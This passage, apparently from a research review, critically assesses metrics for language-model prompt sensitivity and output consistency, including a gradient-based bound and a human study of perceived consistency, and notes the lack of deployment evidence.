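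The evidence that this measure is valid is its negative correlation with output consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer under different templates. But the measure is supposed to be useful mainly for detecting what output consistency misses, and the correlation doesn't show that it does. When most interactions change but the answer doesn't, the changes may predict later failures or may be harmless internal variation. Qin and colleagues could test this by taking questions that a model answers identically under two templates and checking whether the answers to those with the largest changes in interactions change more often under a third.

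They also found that sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. It was also lower in dense models than in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Size, instruction training and worked examples often raise accuracy too, so these findings can't show whether the sensitivity measure adds information beyond accuracy.

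Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from calculus. They treat a model as a smooth function of its internal state h and approximate the effect of a rewording by a straight line. For a next token y, this gives

|change in log probability of y| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖change in h‖.

The right-hand side is the largest possible change for a shift in h of that size. The paper acknowledges that the straight-line approximation may introduce errors. The inequality is a true bound only if the omitted terms are negligible, which is doubtful in later layers, where the states for two equivalent prompts move far apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them grew from near zero to about 70.

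Liu and Chu report that the average bound correlates with PSS within each series of models. They tested 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, in three series of three and one of two. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, and three points are hardly better evidence. Larger models in a series also tend to be more accurate, which could lower both the bound and PSS. A separate experiment gives firmer support for their explanation. When they forced the internal states for two prompts to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell consistently. This shows that differences between the states contribute to differences in output, but not that the bound predicts which model will fail.

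### What people perceive as consistent

A stability score could also fail because it doesn't measure what users mean by consistency. Akgul, in *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)*, warns that a system can look stable by a metric but seem unpredictable to its users, or the reverse. The evidence comes from a user study that he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported in *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin et al., 2025).

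The researchers took 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. They split the prompts about equally among three small open models, and each model answered each of its prompts ten times. Then 2,976 people each rated five pairs of responses for similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. A prompt's consistency is the average similarity over all pairs of its ten responses.

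The best existing metric, based on the similarity of the responses' embeddings, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how consistent a prompt's responses were. A weighted combination of 16 scores calculated from token probabilities reached 0.82 and needs much less computation because it doesn't compare responses. Wu and colleagues conclude that current metrics do not match people's perceptions of consistency very well and recommend more human evaluation.

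That conclusion is somewhat harsher than the figures justify. A correlation of 0.8 is enough to separate clearly consistent prompts from clearly inconsistent ones, but not to reliably rank prompts of similar consistency. The human ratings are also noisy, since most pairs had only three left after trimming, so even a perfect metric would have had a correlation below 1. The results for single pairs of responses are more concerning. The correlation for embedding similarity ranged from 0.91 for Llama on the story questions to 0.51 for Mistral on real users' prompts. For Llama and Gemma, all four similarity metrics did worse on real prompts than on the story questions, and real prompts are closer to what a deployed model receives.

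The study covers repeated answers to the same prompt, so it does not show how people would judge answers to reworded questions. It also deliberately leaves out accuracy. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge a consistency metric by how well it predicts whether an answer is factual. They argue that consistency is a separate property, and that metrics for it should be tested against human judgements of meaning. A metric could match those judgements perfectly and still fail to predict errors.

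### Evidence from deployment

Papers on stability often argue that it matters in real use. Faghih and colleagues, for example, call consistency under rewording a fundamental requirement for reliable deployment. A search of arXiv for papers from June 2025 onwards found no study that links a stability score to recorded failures of a deployed system. A second arXiv search found no study that uses a stability score to predict a model's failures while holding accuracy fixed. Such studies may well exist, because each search was a single query and neither covered news reports, the medical literature or the wider web.

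Wu and colleagues list the effect of imperfect consistency estimates on later tasks as an open question. Akgul recommends that security teams log several responses for each decision, and discard those with low consistency or pass them to a person. A team that did this could also collect the missing evidence if it sent random samples of both low-consistency and other responses to human review and recorded which were wrong. It could then check whether consistency identified the errors better than the model's confidence did, and whether, among kinds of request with equal accuracy, those with lower consistency caused more problems.
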